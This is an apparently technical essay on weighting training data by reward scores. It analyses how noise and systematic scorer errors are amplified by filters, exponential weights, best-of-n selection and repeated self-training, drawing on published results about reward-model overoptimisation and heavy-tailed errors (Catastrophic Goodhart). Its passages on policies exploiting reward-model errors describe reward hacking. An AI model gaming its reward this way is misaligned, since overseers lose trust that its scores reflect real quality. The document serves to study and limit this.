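With exponential weights, the error becomes a multiplier:

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{s + \xi}{\lambda}\right) = \exp\!\left(\frac{s}{\lambda}\right)\exp\!\left(\frac{\xi}{\lambda}\right).$$

If the errors are Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the second factor averages $\exp(\sigma^2/2\lambda^2)$. This is more than 1, because an upward error adds more to the weight than an equal downward error takes away. But if every response has the same amount of noise, every average weight grows by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are normalized. Given enough data, the target distribution is the same as it would be with perfect scores.

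The difficulty is how much data "enough" turns out to be. When a few examples have enormous weights, training depends almost entirely on those few. The effective sample size measures this:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples whose average would be as steady as the weighted average. It equals the size of the dataset when all the weights are equal, and it is close to 1 when one weight is far larger than all the others combined.

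To isolate the effect of the noise, suppose all the true scores are equal. The average of $w$ is then proportional to $\exp(\sigma^2/2\lambda^2)$ and the average of $w^2$ to $\exp(2\sigma^2/\lambda^2)$. In a large dataset of $n$ examples, this gives

$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n} \approx \frac{\exp(\sigma^2/\lambda^2)}{\exp(2\sigma^2/\lambda^2)} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda^2}\right).$$

With $\sigma = 0.3$, a temperature of 0.5 keeps 70% of the data's effective size, 0.2 keeps about 11%, and 0.1 keeps about 0.01%. At a temperature of 0.1, the model mostly imitates the responses whose scores were raised most by random error.

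That last figure depends heavily on rare, very large errors. The most extreme ones would probably not occur in a dataset of 100,000 responses, so the loss of effective sample size would be smaller than the formula implies, though still above 99%. The loss is also smaller when scores have firm upper and lower limits. If every error were exactly +0.3 or −0.3, a temperature of 0.1 would keep about half the data, because each response with a positive error would get about 400 times the weight of the others, but the same weight as every other response with a positive error. Practitioners should therefore compute $n_{\text{eff}}$ from the actual weights. A low value means that training depends on few examples, but not necessarily that the scores are noisy, since real differences in quality also concentrate the weights.

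One remedy is to collect several independent ratings of each response and average them before taking the exponential. Averaging $k$ ratings divides the noise variance by $k$. If responses are plentiful and the budget allows a fixed number of ratings, the practitioner can rate many responses once or fewer responses several times. The effective sample size is then proportional to

$$\frac{1}{k}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\sigma^2}{k\lambda^2}\right),$$

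which is largest at $k = \sigma^2/\lambda^2$, or at one rating each when that ratio is below 1. With $\sigma = 0.3$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the best choice is nine ratings per response. At $\lambda = 0.5$ it is better to rate more responses once. How often to rate each response therefore depends on how sharply the weights will favour high scores.

### A bonus for uncertain scores

The effect of noise on the average weights cancels out only if $\sigma$ is the same for every response. When it differs, the factor $\exp(\sigma^2/2\lambda^2)$ is larger for responses with noisier scores. At $\lambda = 0.2$, a response with $\sigma = 0.3$ gets, on average, about 3.1 times the weight of an equally good response with an exact score.

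This has the same effect as adding $\sigma^2/2\lambda$ to the uncertain response's score. Here the bonus is 0.225, and at $\lambda = 0.1$ it is 0.45, enough to raise a mediocre answer with an uncertain score of 0.5 to the level of an excellent one at 0.95. Such differences in uncertainty can easily arise, for example when some responses are scored by one rating and others by the average of nine ratings. Exponential weighting then favours, on average, the responses that fewer people checked. Someone who can estimate $\sigma$ for each response could subtract the bonus from its score, although this correction is exact only if the errors are Gaussian.

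Thumbs-up ratings show the problem in a simple form. Suppose a fraction $p$ of users would approve of a response, but the dataset records only one user's verdict, as a 1 or a 0. The average exponential weight is

$$p\,e^{1/\lambda} + (1 - p),$$

which is a straight line in $p$. At $\lambda = 0.2$, a response that 90% of users like gets on average only 1.8 times the weight of one that 50% like. If the weights used the approval rates themselves, the ratio would be 7.4. So exponential weights on single yes-or-no ratings behave much like linear ones, however low the temperature. The verdicts on borderline responses are the noisiest, and the bonus for uncertainty wipes out most of the extra sharpness.

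### Cut-offs

Noise can also make a rule with a cut-off keep responses that are worse than their baseline. If a response is truly 0.2 below its baseline and $\sigma = 0.3$, its recorded advantage is positive about 25% of the time. A-LoL trains on the response in those cases but discards it when the recorded advantage is negative, so no negative updates offset the mistaken positive ones. Errors in the estimated baseline have the same effect.

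The table below uses the same five equally common answers, with true scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. It compares the average weights under exact scores with those under scores that have Gaussian errors of 0.3, over a very large number of such answers. The linear rule here allows negative weights.

| Rule | True average, exact scores | True average, noisy scores | Effective data, exact scores | Effective data, noisy scores |
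|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter at 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 60% | 50% |
| Linear | 0.66 | 0.66 | 76% | 60% |
| Advantage, negatives dropped | 0.83 | 0.74 | 36% | 33% |
| Exponential, λ = 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 77% | 54% |
| Exponential, λ = 0.2 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 43% | 4.5% |
| Exponential, λ = 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 26% | 0.003% |

Dropping examples with negative advantages lowers quality here but loses very little effective data, and it still gives higher true quality than linear weighting when the scores are noisy. A-LoL's filter therefore has some resilience to random errors in the scores, though Baheti and colleagues' experiments don't measure it. At low temperatures, exponential weighting still has an excellent target, but the trained model may never get close to it because so few examples determine what the model learns.

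### Two guarantees for exponential weights

Chidambaram and colleagues proved how much random errors can harm the exponential target. They assume that errors average zero, are independent between responses and are sub-Gaussian, meaning that large errors are no more common than under a bell curve of width $\sigma$. Ratings on a bounded scale meet the last condition for some $\sigma$.

Let $V_0(x)$ be the average true score of the data for one prompt and $V_\lambda(x)$ that of the target computed from noisy scores. Their first theorem guarantees, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, that

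$$V_\lambda(x) \ge V_0(x) - 2\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = \sigma\sqrt{2\log(2|\mathcal{A}|/\delta)},$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible responses. The proof has three steps:

1. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, none of the $|\mathcal{A}|$ errors is larger than $\varepsilon$.
2. The exponential target maximises the noisy score minus a penalty for moving away from the data. Staying with the data costs no penalty, so the target's average noisy score must be at least as high as the data's.
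3. Each of those two averages can differ from its true value by at most $\varepsilon$, so the target's true average can be at most $2\varepsilon$ below the data's.

Chidambaram and colleagues' bound may not be informative for large catalogues, although they conclude that it is and stress that the possible loss grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of items. If scores run from 0 to 1, with $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the theorem allows a loss of up to 0.98 for the 3,706 films in their smallest catalogue, which is almost the whole scale. For the roughly 696,000 books in their largest public catalogue, it allows 1.17, which is more than the largest possible loss.

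The bound is even less informative for language. If every possible text of 100 tokens from a 50,000-word vocabulary counts as a response, the bound permits a loss of about 9.3 on the same scale. Counting only the responses recorded for a prompt lowers the permitted loss a great deal, but with five responses it is still 0.65. That version of the guarantee also covers only the ideal reweighting of those five responses, and the trained model can write others.

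The second theorem brings in the temperature. If true scores lie between 0 and $R$, then under the same conditions

$$V_\lambda(x) \ge V_0(x) - R\left(e^{2\varepsilon/\lambda} - 1\right).$$

Errors of at most $\varepsilon$ change each weight, and the sum of the weights, by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon/\lambda}$, so no response's share of the target can change by more than a factor of $e^{2\varepsilon/\lambda}$. When $\lambda$ is at least $2\varepsilon$, the loss is at most $4R\varepsilon/\lambda$. A higher temperature $\lambda$ lowers this bound, but it also brings the target closer to the original data.

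For the film catalogue above, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 requires a temperature of about 10. A perfect film then gets only 10% more weight than a worthless one, so the method is almost ordinary fine-tuning. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be very loose and advise choosing $\lambda$ by validation. Both theorems are correct but too pessimistic to help choose a temperature, because they allow for the worst combination of errors on one prompt and don't account for how errors average out over thousands of prompts.

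### Tests on film and book ratings

Chidambaram and colleagues also tested exponential weighting on three public datasets and one from Netflix. In each, a model takes the items a user has chosen so far and predicts the next one. They first trained a model to imitate users' choices, then trained it further with one of several methods. They tested only on cases where the user rated the next item at least 4.5 out of 5.

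Their main measure, NDCG@10, depends on where that item ranks in the model's recommendations. It is 1 for an item in first place, 0.5 for third place, and 0 for anything outside the top ten. The table shows changes from the imitation model on the public datasets.

| Dataset | Linear weights | Exponential weights | PPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | +10.2% | +12.3% | −76.8% | −93.0% |
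| MovieLens-20M | +5.4% | +9.1% | −33.6% | −88.8% |
| Amazon Books | +6.4% | +8.5% | −71.3% | −97.6% |

On MovieLens-1M, exponential weighting did slightly better than linear weighting, putting the right film in the top ten about 16 more times in 1,530 cases. The advantage is more convincing on the larger datasets, and on Netflix's data exponential weighting roughly doubled NDCG@10. Unlike linear weighting, it has a temperature to tune.

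When the researchers varied the temperature, performance on all three public datasets peaked at a $\lambda$ of roughly 0.5 to 1.0 and fell on both sides. They take the decline at low temperatures as confirmation of their theory about noise, but low temperatures also reduce the effective sample size even when every score is exact, as the table of five answers shows. Because they didn't vary the noise, the curve can't separate the two explanations. A better test would add random errors to the ratings and check whether the best temperature rises.

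On MovieLens-1M, PPO raised the reward model's score by 15.8% while ranking quality fell by more than three-quarters, which is a clear case of overoptimisation. DPO also collapsed, but it was an online version that generated two recommendations and used the reward model to pick the better one. The experiment doesn't test ordinary DPO on fixed pairs, so the two collapses are weaker evidence for fixed data than they seem.

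The paper also claims that PPO and DPO got the highest reward-model scores on all four datasets, but its results contradict this. DPO's reward-model score fell by 12.8% on MovieLens-1M, so exploiting the reward model can't by itself explain why DPO's recommendations got worse. PPO's reward-model score was below that of exponential weighting on MovieLens-20M and the Netflix data. On the Netflix data, PPO's NDCG@10 was only 5% below that of linear weighting, which is too small a gap to call a collapse.

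The reward model was also very poor. On MovieLens-1M its mean squared error was 1.22, compared with 1.24 for predicting the same average rating every time and 0.92 for predicting each film's average. PPO and online DPO were therefore optimising a score that contained little information. Chidambaram and colleagues expect both methods to do better where reward models generalise well, so these results are no reason to expect such a collapse with a good reward model for language.

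The measure also favours imitating users' past choices. It gives credit only for the item that the user chose next, so a model gets nothing for suggesting a film that the user would have loved but never picked. This bias is unlikely to account for a fall of 77%.

Chidambaram and colleagues describe exponential weighting as immune to reward hacking, their term for exploiting errors in the reward model. Their argument depends on using the ratings that users gave to the items in the dataset, without a learned scorer. If a classifier or reward model supplies the scores, its mistakes directly affect the weights. A learned scorer also tends to make the same mistake on similar responses, which violates both theorems' assumption that errors are independent.

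### Corrupted rewards in simulated robots

Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, corrupted the rewards in three fixed datasets of simulated robots learning to run or hop. In one test they replaced the rewards on a random 30% of steps with random numbers between −30 and 30, a range they chose because smaller random errors had little effect on offline algorithms. In an "adversarial" test they reversed the sign of the reward on a random 30% of steps.

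The table gives the average over the three robots for each test. A score of 0 means random behaviour, and 100 means expert behaviour.

| Method | Random rewards | Reversed rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation, ignoring rewards | 23.8 | 23.8 |
| EDAC | 15.2 | 39.6 |
| CQL | 57.6 | 38.3 |
| SQL | 42.6 | 59.6 |
| IQL | 59.1 | 57.8 |
| Robust IQL | 70.5 | 65.0 |

IQL and SQL both imitate recorded actions, weighting them by estimated value. EDAC and CQL use cautious value estimates to discourage actions outside the dataset. IQL did well in both tests, but on random rewards CQL nearly matched it and SQL fell well behind. Weighted imitation can work despite badly corrupted rewards, but not every version does, and it is not the only approach that can.

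The adversarial test is also gentler than its name suggests. Reversing the reward on a random 30% of steps changes its average from $r$ to $0.7r - 0.3r = 0.4r$, so better actions still have higher rewards on average. With exponential weights, this works like a higher temperature combined with extra random noise. Random reversals don't simulate an attack that raises the reward for one particular bad movement.

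To find out why IQL held up, Yang and colleagues removed parts of it while corrupting every element of the data. Removing the special regression that IQL uses to estimate value made the results worse. When they kept the regression but let the policy choose the actions with the highest estimated value, performance fell almost to zero. They conclude that IQL is robust because it imitates recorded actions. This supports the general case for fixed data, since a bad value estimate does less damage when the policy can only copy recorded actions.

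IQL's second advantage over ordinary reward-weighted fine-tuning is that it fits a model to predict value from many recorded steps before taking the exponential. Much of the random error averages out in the prediction. A language model trained with weights of $\exp(\hat{s}/\lambda)$ on individual ratings doesn't get this averaging, so this simpler method would probably handle noisy scores less well than IQL's results suggest.

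Yang and colleagues also prove that the harm from corruption is at most proportional to $\sqrt{\zeta/N}$, where $\zeta$ is the total corruption and $N$ is the size of the dataset. This bound shrinks only if total corruption grows more slowly than the dataset. If a fixed 30% of steps are corrupt, as in the main experiments, $\zeta$ grows in proportion to $N$, so the bound doesn't guarantee that more data will reduce the harm.

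The improved method, Robust IQL, makes three changes. It puts the robot's sensor readings on a common scale, uses a loss that reduces the influence of extreme errors, and trains several value models, using one of their lower estimates. The models' estimates tend to differ more for corrupted steps, so those steps get less weight. This reverses the bonus that plain exponential weighting gives to uncertain scores. However, the researchers chose Robust IQL's settings separately for each robot and type of corruption, which requires knowing in advance how the data was corrupted.

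*Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also uses uncertainty. It estimates a distribution of possible values for each action and treats a wide spread as a sign of corrupted data. The paper reports large improvements over several earlier methods. But a scorer that is confidently wrong would produce little spread, so neither method offers much protection against such errors.

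### Randomly relabelled toxicity scores

*Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (2022) describes a language experiment with deliberately noisy scores. Its method, ILQL, learns to predict the future reward of each possible next token, then uses those predictions to steer a fine-tuned model as it generates text. The researchers trained small GPT-2 models on 4 million Reddit comments. OpenAI's toxicity filter gave each comment a score of 0 if it was not toxic, −5 if moderately toxic and −10 if highly toxic.

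The ILQL experiment added noise by randomly changing the score of every comment rated −5 to either 0 or −10, with equal probability. The average stayed at −5, so this is random error in the strict sense, but it affects only the borderline comments. The experiment compared ILQL with single-step RL, a simpler version of it, and with fine-tuning on only the comments that scored 0.

| Method | Average toxicity score, original labels | Average toxicity score, noisy labels |
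|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | −3.51 | −3.48 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | −0.74 | −1.61 |
| Single-step RL | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ILQL | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The noise made filtered fine-tuning more than twice as bad, because half of the moderately toxic comments now passed the filter. This is the most relevant result for weighted training, since filtering is a simple form of weighting. ILQL and single-step RL held up because they predict the average score of similar text, which was still around −5 for moderately toxic comments.

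In the same example, adding 10 to the scores makes them run from 0 to 10. Linear weighting then gives a moderately toxic comment, which scores 5, half the weight of a harmless one. Random relabelling changes the 5 to either 0 or 10, which leaves the average weight the same. With exponential weights at $\lambda = 2$, relabelling raises a moderately toxic comment's average weight from 8% of a harmless comment's to 50%, about the same as under the filter. Exponential weighting thus plays down these comments much less than before, even though their average score hasn't changed.

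The perfect scores for ILQL and single-step RL call for some caution, because a model can easily avoid toxicity by saying almost nothing. Both methods have a setting that controls how strongly the predictions steer the model. At the strongest setting, single-step RL's replies had zero measured similarity to the real Reddit replies, and ILQL's had very little word overlap with them. With ILQL at a gentler setting and the original labels, word overlap matched that of ordinary fine-tuning. The improvement there was real but smaller than the perfect score suggests, with people judging 4 of 164 comments toxic, against 12 of 158 for filtered fine-tuning.

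The same researchers tried exponential weighting in a game where a model asks questions to identify a picture and loses points for questions that get a yes or no answer. They based the training weights on ILQL's own value predictions. At a temperature of 0.25, the model scored −5.96, close to ILQL's −5.57. At 0.125, it scored −11.75, worse than the −10.85 of ordinary, unweighted fine-tuning. The researchers hadn't added noise, so errors in the value predictions, the concentration of weight on a few examples, or both may have caused the drop.

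Reward-weighted fine-tuning could average over ratings, as ILQL does, if it weighted each example by a score predicted from the text. Random errors in individual ratings would then largely cancel before the exponential could magnify them. But the learned scorer that makes the predictions has systematic errors of its own.

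## How far selection amplifies a scorer's systematic mistakes

If a learned scorer overrates confident medical advice in one reply, it will probably do so throughout the dataset, and all replies with such advice will get too much weight. But a fixed dataset limits how much more common these replies can become in training. Anyone can calculate that limit from the weights alone, without knowing where the scorer goes wrong.

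### The limit and its proof

Take any kind of response, $K$, that makes up a share $a_K$ of the original data. Weighted training imitates a reweighted copy of the data, the training mix, and $K$ makes up a share $b_K$ of that. Write $\bar w$ for the average weight in the whole dataset and $\bar w_K$ for the average weight within $K$. Adding up the weights gives

$$b_K = \frac{\sum_{i \in K} w_i}{\sum_i w_i} = a_K\,\frac{\bar w_K}{\bar w}.$$

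The amplification factor of $K$ is $b_K/a_K$, its share of the mix divided by its share of the data. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so

$$\frac{b_K}{a_K} = \frac{\bar w_K}{\bar w} \le \frac{w_{\max}}{\bar w} = M.$$

No kind of response can grow by more than the largest weight divided by the average weight. The same step limits harm. If response $i$ does an amount of harm $h_i \ge 0$, then

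$$\frac{\sum_i w_i h_i}{\sum_i w_i} \le M \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i,$$

so the expected harm in the mix is at most $M$ times the expected harm in the data.

The proof holds for any scorer, however inaccurate, but it requires non-negative weights. Negative weights can cancel positive ones and bring the average close to zero while individual weights stay large, and then $M$ has no useful upper bound.

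When a prompt has several responses, a flexible model fits each prompt separately, so the limit for each prompt depends on the largest and average weights among that prompt's responses. The limit applies only to the training mix, and a trained model can behave worse than its mix.

### What each weighting rule allows

A filter that keeps a fraction $p$ of the data has a largest weight of 1 and an average weight of $p$, so the limit $M$, the largest weight divided by the average, is $1/p$. Every response it keeps becomes exactly $1/p$ times as common, so the KL divergence of the filtered data from the original data is $\log(1/p)$. For other non-negative weighting rules, the divergence is at most $\log M$.

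Exponential weights on scores from 0 to 1 lie between 1 and $\exp(1/\lambda)$. Their average is at least 1, so $M$ is at most $\exp(1/\lambda)$.

| Rule | Largest possible amplification | Largest possible KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Filter keeping 50% | 2 | 0.7 |
| Filter keeping 10% | 10 | 2.3 |
| Filter keeping 1% | 100 | 4.6 |
| Exponential, λ = 0.5 | 7.4 | 2 |
| Exponential, λ = 0.2 | 148 | 5 |
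| Exponential, λ = 0.1 | about 22,000 | 10 |

The exponential figures are worst cases, and the true value of $M$ is often much lower. The amplification depends on how far the scorer places the bad responses above ordinary ones. Suppose one response in 10,000 falls in the scorer's blind spot and scores 1, while all the others score 0. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the blind-spot share of the mix grows about 6,900-fold, to 69%. If the others score 0.5 instead, it grows only 146-fold, to 1.5%.

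The limit applies to good responses too. If an excellent kind of answer makes up 0.1% of the data, a rule with $M = 10$ can't raise it above 1% of the training mix. An $M$ large enough to let such rare answers dominate training could also let equally rare bad answers dominate it if the scorer overrates them.

### One classifier, several cut-offs

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 responses, of which 2,000 are harmful. A safety classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. Deleting everything it flags removes 1,800 harmful responses and 4,900 harmless ones. That leaves 93,300 responses, 200 of them harmful.

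The harmful share has fallen from 2% to 0.21%, a very good result for a classifier with an obvious blind spot. The 200 missed responses have hardly grown as a share of the data, from 0.20% to 0.21%, because the filter kept 93.3% of the responses. At that rate, filtering can multiply a group's share by at most 1/0.933, or about 1.07.

Now suppose the practitioner uses the same classifier to keep only the 1,000 responses it rates safest, and the 200 harmful responses it missed happen to rank highest. Those 200 make up 20% of the selected data, ten times the harmful share in the unfiltered data, even though the classifier's mistakes are the same as before.

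| Responses kept | Limit on amplification | Harmful share if the 200 rank highest |
|---|---|---|
| 93,300 | 1.07 | 0.21% |
| 50,000 | 2 | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 20% |
| 200 | 500 | 100% |

If we keep 10,000 responses, filtering achieves nothing, and if we keep fewer, it makes things worse than not filtering. This assumes the worst ordering. If the missed responses scored like typical accepted ones, they would make up about 0.21% of the kept responses at every cut-off. If the classifier had passed them only narrowly, a stricter cut-off would remove them. We can't tell which of these will happen from the classifier's 90% detection rate, because that rate doesn't depend on how the accepted responses rank.

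Exponential weights produce the same effect more gradually. Suppose the 200 missed responses score 1.0, the harmless ones that passed score 0.9, and the flagged ones score 0.1. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the missed responses make up 0.58% of the mix, less than three times their original share. At $\lambda = 0.02$, they make up 24%.

### Choosing the best of n samples

Most of the evidence about strong selection comes from best-of-$n$ sampling, which resembles a filter that keeps one response in $n$ and has the same limit. The winner can belong to $K$ only if at least one of the $n$ samples does, and the chance of that is at most $n$ times the chance for a single sample. If 0.2% of samples fall in a blind spot and always outscore the rest, the winner comes from the blind spot 2% of the time at $n = 10$, 18% at $n = 100$ and 64% at $n = 512$.

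Gao and colleagues found a simple curve for the true score under best-of-n sampling. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the true score changes by

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at $d = \alpha/\beta$, when the divergence is four times as large as at the peak. They chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested it at up to $n = 60{,}000$, where it still fitted well. Like their other results, though, the curve describes disagreement between two reward models and not human judgement.

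Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a more general result. Let $\varepsilon$ be the scorer's root-mean-square error on the model's ordinary responses. Their upper bound on how much worse best-of-n does than a good reference policy has two parts. One shrinks as $n$ grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The other grows in proportion to $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$, because a larger sample is also more likely to contain a badly overrated response. They also constructed cases in which best-of-n loses about that much, so a better proof couldn't substantially lower the bound.

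The second part follows from the amplification limit, and the argument works equally well for a fixed dataset. Let $\Delta_i$ be the scoring error on response $i$, and let $u_i = w_i/\bar w$ be that response's own amplification. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error in the mix satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i|\Delta_i| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i^2}\;\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Delta_i^2} \;=\; \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{n}{n_{\text{eff}}}},$$

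where $n$ is now the size of the dataset and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective sample size from the previous section. So a low effective sample size is a warning about systematic errors as well as random ones. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and the weights keep a quarter of the data's effective size, the mix's average score can be wrong by at most 0.2. If they keep 1%, it can be wrong by 1.0, the whole scale.

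Experiments since 2025 suggest that the outcome depends heavily on the scorer. Huang and colleagues drew 8,192 samples per problem from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, on the GSM8K maths problems. Choosing among them with a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the untouched model, while choosing with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised it by 13.1%. The selection was equally extreme in both cases, so a very high limit on how much selection can amplify a scorer's mistakes doesn't have to mean a large loss.

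In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) saw a steeper fall with an OpenAssistant reward model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and dropped to 71.5% at $n = 512$. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%. By then nearly every top-scoring answer was wrong, so the ordering in the 100,000-response example, with the missed responses at the top, is plausible.

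Yu and colleagues address this by penalising unusual responses. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, then subtract its prediction error from the score. This raised GSM8K accuracy at $n = 512$ to 81.1%. They describe the improvement as monotonic, but accuracy in their results peaks at 82.6%, so some of the decline remains.

On BigBench-Hard, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical response gave 22.1% at $n = 512$, against 11.0% for the combined score. The reward model made selection worse there, and the penalty helped mostly by reducing the reward model's influence. Someone could apply the same penalty to the scores in a fixed dataset, but it would not correct a scorer's systematic mistakes on ordinary-looking text.

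Best-of-n can also keep sampling until it produces a very rare kind of response, which is impossible with a fixed dataset, so these experiments overstate the danger of mildly filtering existing text.

### Errors with heavy tails

A KL penalty, the usual safeguard in online training, doesn't provide the same protection as a limit on amplification. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the change in probability over all responses, so a policy can make one very rare response millions of times more common without raising the average much. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this can defeat the penalty completely when the scoring errors have heavy tails. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

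A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential function as $t$ grows. Personal wealth is a familiar example, since a few people are vastly richer than average. Height is not. Kwa and colleagues' proof works as follows:

1. Choose a very high score $t$. Under the original model, responses scoring above $t$ are extremely rare.
2. Make them more common, until their total probability is $c/t$ for some constant $c$.
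3. Each of them adds more than $t$ to the score, so the average score rises by roughly $c$ or more.
4. Now choose a higher $t$. The average score still rises by at least about $c$, but the KL divergence shrinks towards zero.

Suppose a score exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. At $t = 1{,}000$, that is one response in a billion. Raising that probability to 1% adds at least about 10 to the average score, for a KL divergence of only 0.15. At $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, the same gain requires a divergence of about 0.0003. With a light tail, where the probability of exceeding $t$ is $e^{-t}$, the same gain requires a divergence near 10 however high we set $t$, so the KL penalty limits the gain.

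If the high scores come from errors, nearly all of the model's responses are unchanged, and the few with inflated scores may be worthless. The average score can then grow without limit while the average quality is no better than at the start. This proves only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training might well produce a different one.

They also studied filtering, which keeps only the responses that score above a cut-off. If the score is true quality plus an independent error, and the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than quality's, the average quality of the kept responses returns to the average for all responses as the cut-off rises, because extremely high scores almost always come from extremely large errors. If the errors are independent and light-tailed enough, and quality has no upper bound, raising the cut-off instead selects better and better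 responses. A moderate cut-off can help in either case, because the heavy-tail theorem covers only the limit.

Heavy-tailed scores don't seem to explain the overoptimisation that people have observed in reward models. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of token sequences. Most of the distributions resembled a bell curve, though one set of random sequences gave an ambiguous result. The researchers also searched for sequences that Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, would score too highly. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL divergence above 13 and gain less than 0.03 in average score. A more powerful search might find better sequences.

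Kwa and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from errors that depend on quality. In their example, true quality follows a standard normal distribution. The scorer is exactly right about very good and very bad responses, but makes large, normally distributed errors on those within one standard deviation of the average. These errors average zero and have light tails. Yet as the cut-off rises, nearly all the responses that pass are middling ones whose scores are far too high. The paper gives their average quality in the limit as zero. It is actually one standard deviation above average, because the better middling responses need smaller errors to pass, but it rises no further. This seems to me the more realistic worry for a safety classifier, whose scores have a maximum but whose mistakes cluster on particular kinds of text.

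### Capping the weights

A cap on $M$ directly limits how much weighting can amplify rare responses with extreme scores. If $M$ is 100, a response that appears once in a billion can appear at most once in ten million after weighting, whatever its score. The cap also keeps the KL divergence at or below $\log M$, but a limit on the KL divergence doesn't cap $M$.

Exponential weighting badly needs such a cap when scores have no maximum. If 99,999 responses score 10 and a scoring fault gives one other response a 30, that single response gets 99.98% of the total weight at $\lambda = 1$. Capping every weight at 100 times the average reduces its share to 0.1%.

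The practitioner has to calculate the average after capping, because lowering the largest weights lowers the average too. In practice this means looking for a cap $m$ such that

$$m = M \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \min(w_i, m).$$

The average includes the zero weights of discarded examples. A filter that keeps the top 1% therefore has an amplification of 100, even though no weight is above 1. The only way to reduce it is to keep more of the data, because capping individual weights has no effect.

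Another option is a rule whose weights can't grow exponentially in the first place. Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared change in probability and so punishes extreme changes much more severely. For one prompt, the best distribution under this penalty is

$$q(y) = \pi_0(y)\,\max\!\left(\frac{s(y) - v}{\beta},\, 0\right),$$

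where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and $v$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. For scores from 0 to 1, this makes no response more than $1 + 1/\beta$ times as common. At $\beta = 0.1$ the limit is 11. Exponential weights with a temperature of 0.1 allow about 22,000, although $\beta$ and $\lambda$ price different kinds of change, so equal settings aren't equally strict.

This formula is the usual rule of subtracting a baseline, $v$, and dropping negative advantages. The average of the resulting weights is $\beta$. With many scored answers to a prompt, advantage filtering therefore gives the highest average score for a given effective sample size, just as exponential weighting does for a given KL divergence. This result supports A-LoL's filter better than the experiments with Reddit votes do, though the published algorithm weights more steeply than the formula.

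Huang and colleagues tested their penalty as a way to choose among new samples. With the weak OpenAssistant scorer on GSM8K, it turned the 5.6% loss into a 0.9% gain, which is within the margin of error of zero. With the two strongest scorers, it did slightly worse than best-of-n, but the difference was also within the margin of error. The penalty therefore seems to do little harm when the scorer is strong and to be mostly useful when the scorer is poor.

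Capping scores can do harm when the extreme ones reflect real outcomes. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system, where clipping the reward removes any incentive to avoid huge losses. This is rarely a problem with ratings of chat replies.

### Repeating the process removes the limit

The limit applies to one pass over one dataset. Suppose the trained model reproduces its training mix exactly, then generates the next dataset, which the same scorer filters. If each round keeps the top tenth of responses, and those in the scorer's blind spot always rank highest, their share can grow from 0.2% to 2% in the first round and to 20% in the second. In the third, they fill the entire top tenth, and the model trained on it produces nothing else.

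After $k$ such rounds the limit is $(1/p)^k$, which soon becomes too large to matter. Exponential weights compound too. Each round multiplies the target by $\exp(s/\lambda)$, so $k$ rounds at temperature $\lambda$ have the same ideal target as one round at $\lambda/k$. For example, ten rounds at a gentle temperature of 1 have the same ideal target as one round at 0.1.

An early method of this kind is ReST, which Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, tested on machine translation. It alternates between two steps:

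1. In a Grow step, the current model writes several translations of each source sentence, and the method adds them to the original dataset.
2. In an Improve step, a reward model scores everything, a filter keeps the translations above a cut-off, and the model trains on those. Several Improve steps can follow, with cut-offs rising from 0.7 to as high as 0.99.

Extra Improve steps only tighten the filter on the same dataset, so the amplification is at most $1/p$ for the strictest cut-off. The amplification compounds only with extra Grow steps.

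On German-to-English translation, a model trained with ordinary fine-tuning earned an average reward of 70.9 out of 100. ReST raised this to 77.8 with one Grow step and four Improve steps, and to 83.1 with a second Grow step and three more Improve steps. Human raters preferred every version of ReST to ordinary fine-tuning, but their ranking of the versions didn't match the order of the reward scores. Gulcehre and colleagues concluded that a single Grow step was best by human judgement, even though more Grow steps kept raising the reward.

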